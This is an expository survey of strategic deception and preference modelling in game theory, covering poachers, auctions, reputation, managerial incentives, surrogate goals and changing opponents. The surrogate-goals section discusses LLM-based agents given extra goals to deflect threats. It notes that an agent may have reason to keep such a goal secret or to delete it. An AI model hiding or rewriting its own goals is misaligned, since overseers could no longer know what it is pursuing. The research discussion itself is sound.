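*Imitative Follower Deception in Stackelberg Games* (Gan, Xu and colleagues, 2019) studies a leader that expects the follower to lie. In its example, rangers can patrol one of two conservation areas, and a poacher chooses which to attack. The poacher loses 1 if the rangers are patrolling the area it attacks. If they aren't, a type A poacher gains 3 in area 1 and 1/3 in area 2, while a type B poacher gains 1 in either. The two types are equally likely. The rangers gain about 1 if they patrol the area the poacher attacks and lose 1 if they don't.

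If the rangers know the poacher is type A, they should patrol area 1 three-quarters of the time. The poacher then averages 0 and the rangers average 0.5. Against type B, the rangers should divide their time equally, and both sides average 0. A type A poacher who passes for type B therefore faces fewer patrols in area 1, where he has most to gain, and his average rises from 0 to 1.

Gan and colleagues have the rangers announce a menu of patrols, one for each type the poacher might appear to be. The patrol for type B now covers area 1 just over half the time, so that a real type B prefers to attack area 2. A type A poacher who wants to pass for type B must also attack area 2, where he loses on average, so he does better to behave as type A. The rangers lose about 0.005 against real type B poachers but average 0.2475 across both types, compared with 0 if they ignore the deception.

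This works because an imitator has to behave like the type he is imitating, so the rangers can look for a patrol that makes that behaviour unpleasant for him. Finding the best menu is much harder than finding the best lie. If a widely held conjecture in computer science is true, no efficient algorithm can come close to the best menu in every game. The leader can find the best menu efficiently if she may pick the strategy for each type at random and considers only menus that make honesty worthwhile for every type. With only a few types, she can also solve the original problem by slower methods. But the menu has to list every type, whereas the follower in Birmpas and colleagues' model could invent any payoffs.

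Deception can also leave the leader better off. In a prisoner's dilemma with a leader and a follower, both normally defect, because the leader knows the follower would exploit any cooperation. If the follower convincingly pretends to value mutual cooperation, the leader commits to cooperating and both do better. The follower must then resist the temptation to defect, which would be easier if it really had come to value mutual cooperation.

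### Buyers who refuse good prices

Websites sell advertising space in automated auctions, many of which have only one bidder. The price then depends entirely on the reserve price, the minimum the seller will accept. The same advertiser may take part in thousands of auctions a day, so the seller can try to learn what the space is worth to that advertiser. In *Learning Prices for Repeated Auctions with Strategic Buyers*, Amin, Rostamizadeh and Syed (2013) asked what happens when the advertiser knows the seller is trying to learn this.

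Sellers could use a standard "no-regret" algorithm, which over time earns nearly as much per auction as the best single price would have earned, given the buyer's decisions. If an advertiser values each slot at 80 cents and buys whenever the price is lower, the algorithm learns to charge almost 80 cents. But if the advertiser refuses to pay more than 5 cents, the algorithm learns to charge 5 cents. Its guarantee still holds, because no higher price would have produced any sales.

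Amin and colleagues therefore compare the seller's revenue with what it would have earned from an honest buyer at the best fixed price. They call the difference strategic regret. It depends on how patient the buyer is. If the buyer counts a gain in round $t$ at a fraction $\gamma_t$ of its value, its horizon is

$$T_\gamma = \gamma_1 + \gamma_2 + \dots + \gamma_T$$

They proved that when buyers' values lie between 0 and 1, every pricing algorithm has a strategic regret of at least $T_\gamma / 12$ for some buyer. A buyer that cares equally about all of 1,000 rounds has a horizon $T_\gamma$ of 1,000, so the seller can lose at least 83. If each round matters 10% less to the buyer than the one before, the horizon is about 10 and the lower bound on the loss is less than 1.

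The proof again depends on the fact that a buyer with one valuation can always imitate the purchases of a buyer with another. To a patient buyer, the whole series of auctions is therefore like a single meeting where the seller offers a menu of deals, one for each valuation the buyer might claim. No such menu lets the seller extract nearly the full value from every possible buyer, so repeating the auction doesn't help.

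The seller can still quickly estimate what the buyer is willing to pay. If it picks prices at random, regardless of past responses, the buyer has no reason to lie and the estimate will be good. But the seller can't profit from the estimate, because once past responses affect the price, a buyer as patient as the seller has a reason to lie.

Less patient buyers are easier for a seller to deal with. One of Amin and colleagues' algorithms starts with the highest possible price, lowers it by a fixed percentage after each refusal, and never raises it. Suppose the price starts at $1 and falls by 10% each time. An advertiser whose value is 80 cents and who cares half as much about each round as about the previous one will refuse four times and then pay 66 cents. One who cares 99% as much will refuse 25 times and then pay 7 cents. The seller can counter this by lowering the price more slowly. For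 10,000 auctions, the recommended cut is about 1%, and the patient advertiser then refuses 92 times before paying 40 cents.

Another of their algorithms, for buyers whose valuations vary, tests each price many times before choosing one. Repeated testing makes the estimate more accurate. It also makes lying less profitable, because the buyer has to turn down more good offers before it can benefit.

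Amin and colleagues cite evidence from 2007 that real advertisers behaved strategically in search advertising auctions and that this reduced revenue. *Learning in repeated auctions*, a survey by Nedelec, Calauzènes and Perchet (2020), describes how buyers can also influence reserve prices when several of them compete.

Sellers and leaders can also mislead learners. *Optimism as a Vulnerability* (2026) considers a follower that favours the option with the highest optimistic estimate, which is the option's average payoff so far plus a bonus if it has seldom been tried. The leader first gives one option a high payoff, then switches to a strategy that benefits the leader and makes that option a poor choice. The follower keeps choosing it for a while because of its high past payoffs. In a certain class of games, the leader gets a higher payoff this way than by committing openly to any strategy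 against a fully informed follower. *From No-Regret to Strategically Robust Learning in Repeated Auctions* (2026) aims to design bidding algorithms that an auctioneer can't exploit in this way.

### Reputation

An incumbent firm in the entry game from Harsanyi's theory might cut its prices just to look like the type that fights entrants. In 1982, David Kreps and Robert Wilson, and separately Paul Milgrom and John Roberts, explained when this makes sense.

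A chain store with branches in 20 towns faces a different potential entrant in each town, one after another. Entrants have the same payoffs as before, so each stays out if it thinks a price war is more likely than not. In each town, an accommodating store gets 2 if the entrant stays out, 0 if it shares the market, and −1 if it fights. If everyone knows the store is accommodating, it will share in the last town, since it has nobody left to deter. Fighting in the nineteenth town would therefore not deter the last entrant, so the store shares there too. The same reasoning applies back to the first town, so every entrant enters.

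This seems wrong, because one would expect the store to fight early entrants to scare off later ones. It will do so if the entrants are even slightly unsure of its type. Let $p$ be the probability that the store is a fighting type. The last entrant stays out if $p$ is above one half. With two towns left, an accommodating store can bluff just often enough that a fight raises the last entrant's belief to one half. This requires bluffs to be as likely as genuine fights, so the total chance of a fight is $2p$. The entrant in the second-to-last town therefore stays out if $2p$ is above one half, which means $p$ is above one quarter.

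The threshold halves again with each additional town. With seven towns left it is 1/128, or about 0.8%, so if entrants think there is a 1% chance that the store is a fighting type, the first 14 stay out. The store can deter them without fooling them. They know that it is probably accommodating, but they also know that an accommodating store would fight this early to protect its reputation.

Fudenberg and Levine (1989), in *Reputation and Equilibrium Selection in Games with a Patient Player*, proved a more general result about a long-lived player who meets a series of opponents. Each opponent plays once and has seen all the earlier games. The argument doesn't require working out the equilibrium. Suppose the store fights every entrant, and that entrants initially give a 1% probability to a "committed" type that always fights. An entrant only enters if it thinks the chance of a fight, $\pi$,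 is at most one half. When the store fights, Bayes' rule changes the probability $\mu$ of the committed type to

$$\mu' = \frac{\mu \times 1}{\pi} \ge 2\mu$$

Each surprise at least doubles the belief in the committed type, so six surprises raise it from 1% to at least 64%. That alone makes a fight more likely than not, so nobody else enters. For any initial belief $\mu_0$, the number of surprises can't exceed $\log_2(1/\mu_0)$. Even if $\mu_0$ were one in a million, there could be at most 19.

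The store can therefore guarantee itself an average payoff close to 2 per period by fighting every time, if it is patient enough. At worst, it fights six price wars first and then has the market to itself. If each period matters 99% as much to the store as the one before, its average payoff in this worst case is 1.82. At 90%, the average is 0.59, and at 50% it is negative, so the guarantee is useless to an impatient store. The store would get 2 in a Stackelberg game, where it could commit to fighting, so a small doubt about its preferences helps a patient store almost as much as the ability to make a binding promise.

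Fudenberg and Levine note that the result needs changing when the players don't move simultaneously, because opponents may then be unable to tell some strategies apart. This doesn't hurt the store in the chain-store game, since an entrant that stays out never sees a price war but has done what the store wanted. It does hurt a restaurant with a bad reputation, because people who stay away never find out that the food is good and so don't change their minds.

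### Reputations that fade and reputations that last

Unlike entrants, who can see whether the store fights, customers often can't see what a firm does. For example, a restaurant might choose between fresh and frozen ingredients. It makes more money with frozen ones, but customers will pay high prices only if they expect fresh ones. With fresh ingredients 20% of meals are disappointing, and with frozen ones 60% are. Customers know how many meals have been disappointing, and they think the restaurant may be committed to fresh ingredients whatever the cost.

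Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson (2003) proved in *Imperfect Monitoring and Impermanent Reputations* that an ordinary restaurant can't forever keep a reputation for being committed to fresh ingredients. If customers expected even ordinary restaurants to use fresh ingredients every day, they would learn nothing from a bad meal about whether a restaurant was ordinary or committed. An ordinary restaurant could then use frozen ingredients without harming its reputation. So customers must expect it to use frozen ingredients at least occasionally, and every meal therefore gives them a little evidence about which type it is.

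A good reputation makes this worse. If customers are 99% sure that the restaurant is committed, and think that an ordinary one would use frozen ingredients half the time, one bad meal lowers their confidence only to 98%, so a single lapse does little harm to its reputation. But if the restaurant keeps lapsing, customers eventually notice that 40% of the meals are disappointing instead of 20%, and become practically certain that it is ordinary.

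If customers could see into the kitchen, a single frozen fish would expose the restaurant, and fear of exposure could keep it honest indefinitely. The result also requires that an ordinary firm wouldn't choose the committed behaviour in a one-off game, because a reputation for doing what is in one's interest anyway can last. *Disappearing Private Reputations in Long-Run Relationships* (Cripps, Mailath and Samuelson, 2004) later extended the argument to reputations that the firm itself can't observe.

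This is consistent with an earlier result by Drew Fudenberg and David Levine, who showed in 1992 that a patient enough player still does well on average when opponents see only imperfect signals. That average is calculated from the beginning of the game, and a patient restaurant can profit from its reputation for a very long time before losing it. But Cripps and colleagues point out that the later result matters more to the restaurant's future customers and to someone who comes across it without knowing how long it has been open.

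All of this assumes that the restaurant's type never changes. Cripps and colleagues suggested that a theory of lasting reputations needs a way to renew customers' uncertainty, and *Impermanent Types and Permanent Reputations* (Ekmekci, Gossner and Wilson, 2012) showed that occasional changes of type can do this. Suppose the restaurant has a one in 1,000 chance of being sold each day, customers don't hear about the sale, and 1% of new owners are committed to fresh ingredients. However bad the restaurant's record, customers must then allow at least a one in 100,000 chance that a committed owner has just taken over.

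The restaurant can always rebuild its reputation from this small doubt. If customers could see the ingredients, 17 doublings would raise the belief from one in 100,000 to near certainty. It takes longer when they can judge only by the quality of the meals. Ekmekci and colleagues found that a patient player can secure nearly the Stackelberg payoff from any point in the game, provided that replacements are rare enough and the committed types are varied enough. If owners changed every week, customers would learn little about the current one from last month's meals.

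If the restaurant's preferences are fixed, customers who assume so will eventually work out what they are. It is more realistic to allow for a change of owner, but then customers can never be certain what the preferences are.

### Steering an agent into revealing its goal

Most methods of inferring goals wait for informative behaviour to occur. A modeller can also try to bring it about. Ghose, Gitelson and colleagues (2026), in *Robots Influencing Humans to Reveal their Goals during Collaboration and Competition*, programmed robots to steer people towards "critical decision points", where people with different goals would do different things next. They score each situation $s$ by adding up the disagreement between every pair of possible goals:

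$$M(s) = \sum_{i<j} D\big(\pi_i(s), \pi_j(s)\big)$$

Here $\pi_i(s)$ gives the probabilities of a person's next actions if they have goal $i$, and $D$ measures how much two sets of probabilities differ. If a person is making either a salad or a stew, an observer can't tell which when the person fetches the kale, because both recipes need it, but can tell when the person puts it in a bowl or a pan.

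In the cooking experiment, a robot and a person took turns preparing one of 30 meals, and only the person knew which. The robot looked four moves ahead and preferred actions that were useful for many recipes but left the person with a revealing choice. For example, it fetched the remaining ingredients for both salad and stew, leaving the kale for the person to use. In simulations, the average recipe took 18.7 steps. This robot's mistakes added 0.7 steps, compared with 7.0 for a robot that tried to learn as much as possible from each move and 11.0 for one that acted on its best guess.

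In a game of hide-and-seek, a seeker using the same method let the hider see it, which made the hider run towards a critical decision point. The seeker then moved out of sight and watched where the hider went. With real robots, the seeker took an average of 27 steps to catch the hider. It took 24 more steps when it only tried to get closer, and 39 more when it explored at random.

However, none of these people were trying to mislead the robot. The simulated cooks followed the same recipe models the robot had learned from, and one of the researchers played the human in the trials with real robots. Even the hider went back to its planned route as soon as it thought nobody was watching. The robot also had a complete list of possible goals and assumed the person would stick to one of them.

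A patient deceiver can defeat this kind of test. In Gan and colleagues' example, the rangers reach a critical decision point when they spend 60% of their time patrolling area 1. An honest type A poacher then attacks area 1 and gains 0.6 on average, while type B attacks area 2. To pass for type B, a type A poacher must also attack area 2, where he loses 0.2, so he gives up 0.8 that season. If the rangers believe him and don't use the menu, he gains 1 in every later season instead of 0. He will therefore lie if he values each season at least 45% as much as the one before.

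If the rangers repeat the test for ten seasons before deciding, lying benefits only a poacher who values each season more than 92% as much as the one before. But the test patrol isn't the best one against either type, so the rangers lose between 0.2 and 0.3 in each season they use it. The seller of advertising space has the same problem and can make the buyer's lies more expensive only by testing for longer.

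Probing works better when the deceiver has no later rounds in which to make up for what the deception lost, or can't reach the goal without revealing it. For example, a person who wants a salad can mislead the robot by putting the kale in the pan, but will then get stew instead of salad.

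## Adopting different goals because others respond to them

In a prisoner's dilemma, a follower who valued mutual cooperation could win the leader's cooperation without pretending to value it. An agent can therefore sometimes serve its original goals better by adopting different ones, as long as others can see the change and respond to it.

Thomas Schelling explored this idea in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960). A negotiator who visibly limits their own future choices can change what others do, for example by handing the decision to someone with different incentives. In one of Schelling's examples, an insurance company can threaten to sue more convincingly than a driver settling a claim out of court, because the company has to consider its reputation in later claims.

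### Managers who want to sell too much

In 1985 the economist John Vickers applied this idea to firms. An owner who cares only about profit may earn more by hiring a manager who also cares about output. *Equilibrium Incentives in Oligopoly* (Fershtman and Judd, 1987) works out what happens when every owner can do this.

Suppose two firms make the same product, and the price minus the cost of making a unit is $12 minus the total number of units. If the firms make $q_1$ and $q_2$ units, firm 1's profit is

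$$q_1(12 - q_1 - q_2)$$

Firm 1's most profitable output is $(12 - q_2)/2$, where $q_2$ is firm 2's output. When both managers maximise profit, each firm makes 4 units, because $(12 - 4)/2 = 4$. Each firm then earns 4 dollars a unit, or 16 dollars in total.

Firm 1's owner would rather make 6 units, because firm 2's best response would be to make 3, and firm 1 would earn $18. But firm 2 has no reason to believe an announcement that firm 1 will make 6 units, because if firm 2 cut back to 3, firm 1's most profitable output would be 4.5.

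The owner can solve this problem by giving the manager a $3 bonus per unit and lowering the basic salary to compensate. The manager then maximises $q_1(15 - q_1 - q_2)$, so the best response to 3 units is now 6. Firm 2's manager knows about the contract and cuts output to 3. Firm 1 earns what the leader would earn in a Stackelberg game.

Firm 2's owner, who is now earning $9, can also offer a bonus. One of $2.25 would raise firm 2's profit to about $10.13, and firm 1's owner would then want to adjust the first bonus. The adjustments stop when both bonuses are $2.40:

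| Bonus per unit | Output of firms 1 and 2 | Profit of firms 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|
| None | 4 and 4 | $16 and $16 |
| $3 at firm 1 only | 6 and 3 | $18 and $9 |
| $2.40 at both | 4.8 and 4.8 | $11.52 and $11.52 |

A bonus raises the owner's profit by making the rival's manager cut back production. When both managers have bonuses, neither firm cuts back, and the extra output only lowers the price. Both owners would be better off if neither offered a bonus, but neither can gain by dropping it alone. If only firm 2's owner dropped the bonus, firm 2 would make 3.2 units and earn $10.24.

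In Fershtman and Judd's model, owners reward managers for sales revenue rather than output. This has the same effect because it makes managers give too little weight to costs. If a unit costs $12 to make, a manager whose reward depends 80% on profit and 20% on revenue acts as if it cost $9.60.

The result reverses if the firms sell slightly different products and compete by setting prices. A rival usually responds to a higher price by raising its own, so owners penalise sales to make their managers less aggressive. Prices rise and both firms earn more. With quantity competition, Fershtman and Judd show that the distortion of managers' incentives disappears as the number of firms grows. A monopolist has no reason to distort them because it has no rival to influence.

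All this works only if the rival's manager knows about the contract. Fershtman and Judd argue that this is a reasonable assumption because contracts last a long time and owners want rivals to know about them. However, an owner whose rival has cut back to 3 units could secretly tell their own manager to make 4.5, and earn $20.25 instead of $18. A rival who suspects this won't cut back, so the contract must be hard to change secretly as well as easy to see.

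A manager with a $3 bonus per unit behaves exactly like a profit-maximiser whose unit costs are $3 lower. A rival who sees only the firm's output can't tell the two apart, but its best response is the same in either case. The manager's utility function can also stay the same throughout the competition. But the stable-preference assumption also claims that an agent's preferences would be the same if nobody were modelling it, and that claim fails here. The owner gave the manager these preferences only because a rival would take them into account.

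### Preferences that spread because others can see them

Evolution can produce the same effect without anyone choosing it. *Evolution of Preferences* (Dekel, Ely and Yilankaya, 2007) models a large population of people who meet at random and play the same game. Each person acts on their own preferences, which may differ from the game's true payoffs, but the true payoffs determine which preferences become more common.

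Suppose they play the earlier prisoner's dilemma, which gives a player 2 for mutual cooperation, 1 for mutual defection and 3 for defecting alone. Everyone defects at first. Then a few newcomers arrive who like to cooperate with anyone who will cooperate with them. If people can see each other's preferences, the newcomers get 2 when they meet each other and 1 when they meet anyone else. They do better on average than the original population, so their preferences spread.

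If preferences are hidden, the newcomers can't recognise each other. They expect defection from everyone and defect too, so they gain nothing. Even if a population started out cooperating, the cooperation would not last, because a selfish newcomer would get a payoff of 3 in nearly every meeting.

Dekel and colleagues proved a general version of this contrast. When players can observe each other's preferences, a stable outcome must be efficient, meaning that they couldn't all do better. If preferences are hidden, a stable outcome must be an equilibrium of the game with its true payoffs, but it need not be efficient.

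These conclusions mostly hold when people observe preferences almost always or almost never. The exception is inefficient equilibria in which anyone who switched alone would lose. These are stable when preferences are completely hidden, but even a tiny chance of seeing an opponent's preferences clearly can make some of them unstable. Pardo (2017), in *A note on "Evolution of Preferences"*, showed that these equilibria remain stable if people receive only a very vague signal of each other's preferences, however often they receive it.

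The efficiency result doesn't apply to the duopoly, because Dekel and colleagues allow any preferences over outcomes, whereas Fershtman and Judd's owners can adjust only the weight on sales. No contract in Fershtman and Judd's model makes a manager want to keep output low as long as the rival does. The two owners therefore earn only $11.52 each, even though they can see each other's contracts and could earn $18 each by making 3 units apiece. Fershtman and Judd excluded contracts that reward a manager for the competitor's profits, partly because such contracts might count as illegal collusion.

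Heifetz, Shannon and Spiegel showed in *What to Maximize If You Must* (2007) that in almost every game where players can observe each other's preferences, a player can benefit from preferences that differ from its true payoffs. For almost any way of distorting the player's preferences, some amount of distortion helps. A population in which more successful preferences spread will therefore not settle on maximising the true payoffs. Economists often defend the assumption that firms maximise profit by arguing that competition eliminates those that don't, but that argument fails under these conditions.

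The duopoly shows why a small distortion can be worthwhile. A bonus of 30 cents a unit leads the manager to produce slightly more than the most profitable output. If the rival still made 4 units, this would cost the firm only 2 cents, because profit hardly changes near its maximum. But the rival cuts back to 3.9 units, and the firm's profit rises from $16 to $16.38. The gain from the rival's response exceeds the direct cost as long as the distortion is small enough and in the right direction. Heifetz and colleagues add that payoff-maximising preferences need not prevail even when others observe preferences imperfectly.

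### Surrogate goals

The manager's bonus works by taking profit from a rival. In *Using surrogate goals to deflect threats*, Baumann proposed changing an agent's preferences in a way that would protect it without taking anything from the other side. A surrogate goal is a harmless extra goal, meant to draw threats away from what the agent originally cared about. In his example, a woman who might face death threats comes to care strongly that no platinum sphere exactly 42.82 cm across should exist. An extortionist can now threaten to make the sphere. She may still pay, but she survives if she refuses and he carries out the threat.

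People can't easily change their goals like this, so Baumann had AI systems in mind. Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) give a more practical example in *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*. Bob has an AI agent that makes business decisions for him. Alice threatens to spend $100 on advertisements attacking his business unless the agent withdraws from a local market. Bob could make his agent care as much about preventing Alice from burning $100 as about preventing her from spending it on the advertisements.

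Suppose the agent refuses such demands 30% of the time, Alice always carries out her threats, and the advertisements would cost Bob $1,000. Each threat to advertise then does him $300 of damage on average, while with a threat to burn money he can lose only the market. Alice spends the same amount and gets her way equally often with either threat. She would be worse off if Bob instead committed the agent to refusing every demand, and Baumann warns that she might punish such a commitment to discourage others.

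However, the scheme works only if Alice chooses the harmless threat. If both threats cost her the same and work equally well, she has no reason to prefer burning money to advertising. To give her one, Bob could make the agent slightly less likely to give in to threats of advertising. But if Alice didn't understand the scheme and threatened to advertise anyway, the agent would be less likely to give in than Bob originally wanted.

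Making the two threats equally costly is also hard when threateners know their own costs and Bob doesn't, a problem that Baumann (2019) analysed in *Surrogate goals and private information*. Suppose the same campaign would cost one rival $60, because it owns a newspaper, and another $140. The second rival would switch to a surrogate threat that costs $100, but the first wouldn't. Lowering the cost to $60 would get both to switch, but it would also make threatening Bob much cheaper for the second rival and so encourage more threats.

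The threatener must also believe that the agent has the surrogate goal. The agent could pretend to have it, but Alice might see through the pretense. If the agent really has the goal and she doesn't believe it, she threatens to advertise, which leaves Bob no worse off than before. Once the agent has adopted the goal, though, it has a reason to keep it secret, since nobody would threaten to burn money without knowing that the agent minded. Baumann therefore suggests announcing the change before making it. He also thinks advanced AI systems might be able to verify each other's goals by running accurate simulations.

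A surrogate goal also shouldn't change the agent's other behaviour. Platinum spheres of that size are rare enough not to matter in ordinary life, but burning money is more common, and Bob wouldn't want his agent to spend its time preventing it. The goal could be limited to situations where someone makes a threat, but then the agent has to distinguish threats from ordinary offers to trade, which Baumann considers difficult.

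The AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky objected that an agent with a surrogate goal would not want to keep it. Once the agent cares about the sphere, it has the same reason to protect that goal with another surrogate, or to delete the goal so that nobody can threaten it. Baumann replied that the agent could also care about keeping its new goals, but admitted that it isn't clear how to arrange this. He added that the problem doesn't arise for agents that choose the best overall policy in advance and stick to it, because they could take threats about the sphere seriously without caring about it.

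### Testing the idea with language models

Oesterheld and colleagues tried to make language models respond to threats of burning money exactly as they would to ordinary threats. They wrote 101 scenarios, each with an ordinary threat and a surrogate threat that would cost the threatener the same. They then compared four methods, including explaining the surrogate goal in the prompt and training the model on examples.

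A third method split the task into three prompts. The model first judged whether the scenario contained a surrogate threat. If it did, the model rewrote the scenario with the corresponding ordinary threat. It then responded to the rewritten version under a prompt that did not mention surrogate goals. The prompts were separate because a model that can tell that a threat is harmless may be less inclined to give in. The fourth method added training for the rewriting step.

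Training on examples and the three-step method worked about equally well, and both did much better than the simple prompt. The three-step method had the fewest side effects, because it leaves the model's response unchanged whenever the first step finds no surrogate threat. The training experiments used GPT-3.5, a model from 2022, so simple prompting may work better on newer models.

With the three-step method, the language model never acquires a new goal. It responds to an ordinary threat that it believes to be real, and only the system as a whole behaves as if it cared about burnt money. A threatener can predict the response without knowing how the system produces it. But the experiments tested only whether responses to the two kinds of threat matched. To show that surrogate goals protect anyone, researchers would also have to test whether threateners choose the harmless threat.

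### Safe Pareto improvements

Surrogate goals are a special case of safe Pareto improvements, described in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Delegated Game Playing* (Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2021). A Pareto improvement makes at least one player better off and nobody worse off. It is "safe" if the players can be sure of this without knowing how the original game would have turned out.

In their example, two countries both want a desert that contains oil, and each appoints a commission to decide whether to demand it. An armed country can overrun an unarmed one, so both commissions will bring an army whatever they decide. The payoffs are:

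| | Country 2 demands | Country 2 holds back |
|---|---|---|
| Country 1 demands | −3, −3 (war) | 2, 0 |
| Country 1 holds back | 0, 2 | 1, 1 |

The two governments can agree to keep their armies at home. If both countries then demand the desert, there is no war and each gets 1. However, the governments instruct their commissions to treat this outcome as worth −3. The commissions face the same payoffs as before, so they should make the same choices. The only difference is that conflicting demands no longer lead to war.

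In the game's symmetric equilibrium, each country demands the desert a quarter of the time, so war breaks out one time in 16. The agreement raises each country's average payoff from 0.75 to 1. Even if the governments don't expect this equilibrium and each is confident that the other will back down, neither can lose by agreeing.

The false preferences are essential because if the commissions knew that a clash was harmless, both would always demand the desert and each country would get 1. A government that expected to get 2 would reject that arrangement. Each government must also make its instruction depend on the other's, for example by telling its commission to demand the desert with an army if the other government doesn't give a matching instruction.

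Oesterheld and Conitzer assume that the commissions never choose an option that is worse than another whatever the other side does, and that they play games with the same structure in the same way. But names and context can affect how people play. A commission that knows no soldiers are involved may find it hard to be as cautious as it would be about a war. Oesterheld and Conitzer reply that the game's description should include any context that matters, but they don't model this.

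The desert example also needs a harmless version of every action, which many games lack. Sauerberg and Oesterheld's *Promises Made, Promises Kept* (2026) avoids this requirement with "token games", in which the players first commit to what they will do for each result, then write down moves that have no effect in themselves. Their *Expanding and Evaluating the Applicability of Safe Pareto Improvements* (2026) adds payments between the players and bets with outsiders.

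One of their examples is a game of chicken. If both players dare, each gets −9, and if both swerve, each gets 3. If only one dares, that player gets 5 and the other gets 1. The players write down their moves and agree that if both write "dare", they will both swerve instead and each pay 12 to an outsider. Each still ends up with $3 - 12 = -9$, so they have as much reason to be cautious as before. But the outsider will pay in advance for the chance to receive 24. If each player dares one time in six, that chance is worth $24/36$, or about 0.67, and the players can split the price. The players keep this payment whatever happens, while the outsider risks losing it.

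### Getting everyone to agree

A game may have several safe improvements that benefit the players differently, and the players can disagree about which to use. Sauerberg and Oesterheld tested their methods on random two-player games of seven sizes, with 50,000 games of each size. Allowing payments in token games made improvements much more common and larger. It also tended to make choosing between them harder, because the players could divide the gains in more ways.

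Oesterheld and Conitzer assumed that the players can't put probabilities on how their representatives will act. DiGiovanni, Clifton and Macé (2025), in *Safe Pareto Improvements for Expected Utility Maximizers in Program Games*, considered players who can, and who use programs that renegotiate when their original demands are incompatible. DiGiovanni and his coauthors found conditions under which each player would choose to take part and would do at least as well as it would by giving in completely to the other's demands.

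The Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group that studies conflict between AI systems, points out that these conditions are demanding. For example, each player must be able to verify how the other's program would have responded to different programs. The players must also not expect that opponents who reject the scheme will bargain harder against those who accept it.

A player who expects conflict to be harmless may also demand more. It might ask for 60% of a disputed resource instead of 50%, which would give the other side good reason not to take part. The Center suggests that players may have to show that they would have made the same demands if the other side were not taking part. It has not settled whether this is enough, or whether the demands must also match what a player would have asked for if it had known in advance that the other side would refuse.

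An agent may therefore have to adopt a surrogate goal before it makes any other bargaining commitments. If Bob's agent already cares about burnt money when it decides how often to refuse, it has a reason not to refuse too often. If Bob sets the refusal rate for threats to burn money after planning to add the surrogate goal, he can set it high at no risk to his business. Alice would then do better to keep threatening him with advertisements.

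## Opponents who change during play

Some agents change during a game, so an agent modelling them has to predict behaviour that keeps shifting. Researchers who study learning agents call this problem non-stationarity. It has at least three causes: an agent may receive new information, find a better strategy for the same goal, or acquire a new goal.

### Three explanations for one offer

Suppose the landlord from the earlier negotiation, who has always asked for a three-year lease, suddenly offers the flat for one year at $1,100. She could have any of these reasons:

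- She has heard that rents will soon rise sharply, and a long lease would lock in today's rent.
- She still wants three years, but has noticed that tenants who get a one-year offer will pay extra for a longer lease.
- She wants the flat for her son next year.

The tenant sees the same offer in each case but should reply differently. If the landlord expects higher rents, a three-year lease with rent that follows the market could suit them both. If she has found a better bargaining strategy, the tenant should keep proposing $900 for three years, because her priorities haven't changed. If she wants the flat back, the tenant's estimate of her priorities is useless, and they can only negotiate the rent for a single year.

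These replies also help the tenant find out which explanation is right. A landlord who wants the flat for her son will refuse both three-year leases, while one who expects rents to rise will refuse only the one with a fixed rent. A landlord who is bluffing would be happy with either, though she may refuse at first to keep up the bluff.

Whether the landlord has a new goal depends partly on what her utility function covers. If it includes her son's welfare, learning that he needs a home gives her new information without changing her goal. But the tenant's model covers only rent and lease length, so in that model her preference for a long lease has reversed.

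### The cost of assuming a fixed type

Suppose an opponent is one of two types. Type A shows heads in 80% of rounds and type B in 20%. The modeller bets on what the opponent will show, and wins or loses 1 point each time. It starts with even odds on the two types. Each heads then multiplies the odds on type A by four, and each tails divides them by four. In 20 typical rounds with type A, the modeller sees 16 heads and 4 tails, so the odds on type A reach

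$$4^{16-4} = 4^{12} \approx 17 \text{ million to } 1$$

Now the opponent switches to type B, which averages 0.6 more tails than heads per round. A modeller that assumes the type never changes needs $12/0.6 = 20$ more rounds to get back to even odds. It won about 12 points by betting on heads in the first 20 rounds, and it loses them in the next 20. If it had watched type A for 200 rounds, it would need another 200 to recover.

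A second modeller allows a 5% chance of a switch before each round. If it gives type A probability $p$ after one round, it starts the next with

$$0.95p + 0.05(1-p)$$

This keeps the modeller from ever starting a round more than about 93% sure that it faces type A, however many heads it sees. One tails lowers the probability to 78%, and a second in a row lowers it to 43%, so the modeller starts betting on tails. After a real switch, it takes about three rounds on average to change its bet.

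The second modeller also makes mistakes that the first would not. Type A shows two tails in a row by chance about once every 30 rounds, and the modeller then bets on the wrong side until it sees heads again. Assuming a lower switching rate makes these errors rarer but delays the response to a real switch. If the modeller assumes only a 0.1% chance of a switch per round, it needs to see five tails in a row before it changes its bet.

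### Discounting, detecting and recognising

*A Survey of Learning in Multiagent Environments* (Hernandez-Leal, Kaisers and colleagues, 2017) sorts learning algorithms by how they handle change. The simplest ignore it. Fictitious play, for example, gives a move from the first round as much weight as one from the last. Makers of commercial games tended to keep computer-controlled characters fixed because, according to *Opponent Modelling and Commercial Games* (van den Herik, Donkers and Spronck), publishers feared that characters that kept learning after release would pick up undesirable behaviour.

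Another approach is to discount old data. A modeller estimating how often the opponent shows heads might multiply the weight of every past round by 0.9 each time it adds a new one. After a switch from 80% heads to 20%, its estimate falls below half in about seven rounds. But the estimate depends on so few rounds that it typically fluctuates by nine percentage points even when the opponent stays the same. With a factor of 0.99, it fluctuates by only three points but takes 69 rounds to fall below half.

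A modeller can also keep all its data until it detects a change. In one standard method, the cumulative-sum test, a score rises by 1 for each tails and falls by 1 for each heads, but never goes below 0. When the score reaches a threshold, the modeller concludes that the opponent has switched. For types A and B, the threshold has these effects:

| Threshold | Average rounds to detect a switch | Average rounds before a false alarm |
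|---|---|---|
| 2 | 2.8 | 30 |
| 3 | 4.5 | 135 |
| 4 | 6.1 | 560 |

Raising the threshold by 1 delays detection by less than two rounds and makes false alarms at least four times rarer. The test works this well because the modeller already knows what the opponent will switch to. Without that knowledge, a modeller has to compare recent rounds with earlier ones, which takes more data. Discounting suits gradual change better, because there is no single moment to detect.

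After detecting a change, the modeller still has to learn what the opponent is doing now. Estimating the new frequency of heads to within ten percentage points, with 95% confidence, takes about 60 rounds. A library of known opponents can shorten this learning. In an example from Hernandez-Leal and colleagues, an opponent in the repeated prisoner's dilemma alternates between tit-for-tat and a strategy called Pavlov, which cooperates only if both players made the same choice in the previous round. A modeller that has already learned a reply to each strategy only has to recognise which one the opponent is using.

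The library fails when the opponent's behavior matches none of its types. If it contains only types A and B, an opponent who shows heads half the time will look like A after a few heads and like B after a few tails.

The survey ranked "theory of mind" methods, which model how the opponent reasons about the modeller, as the most sophisticated. But five of the seven such methods in its table assume that the opponent doesn't adapt, and the other two allow only slow change.

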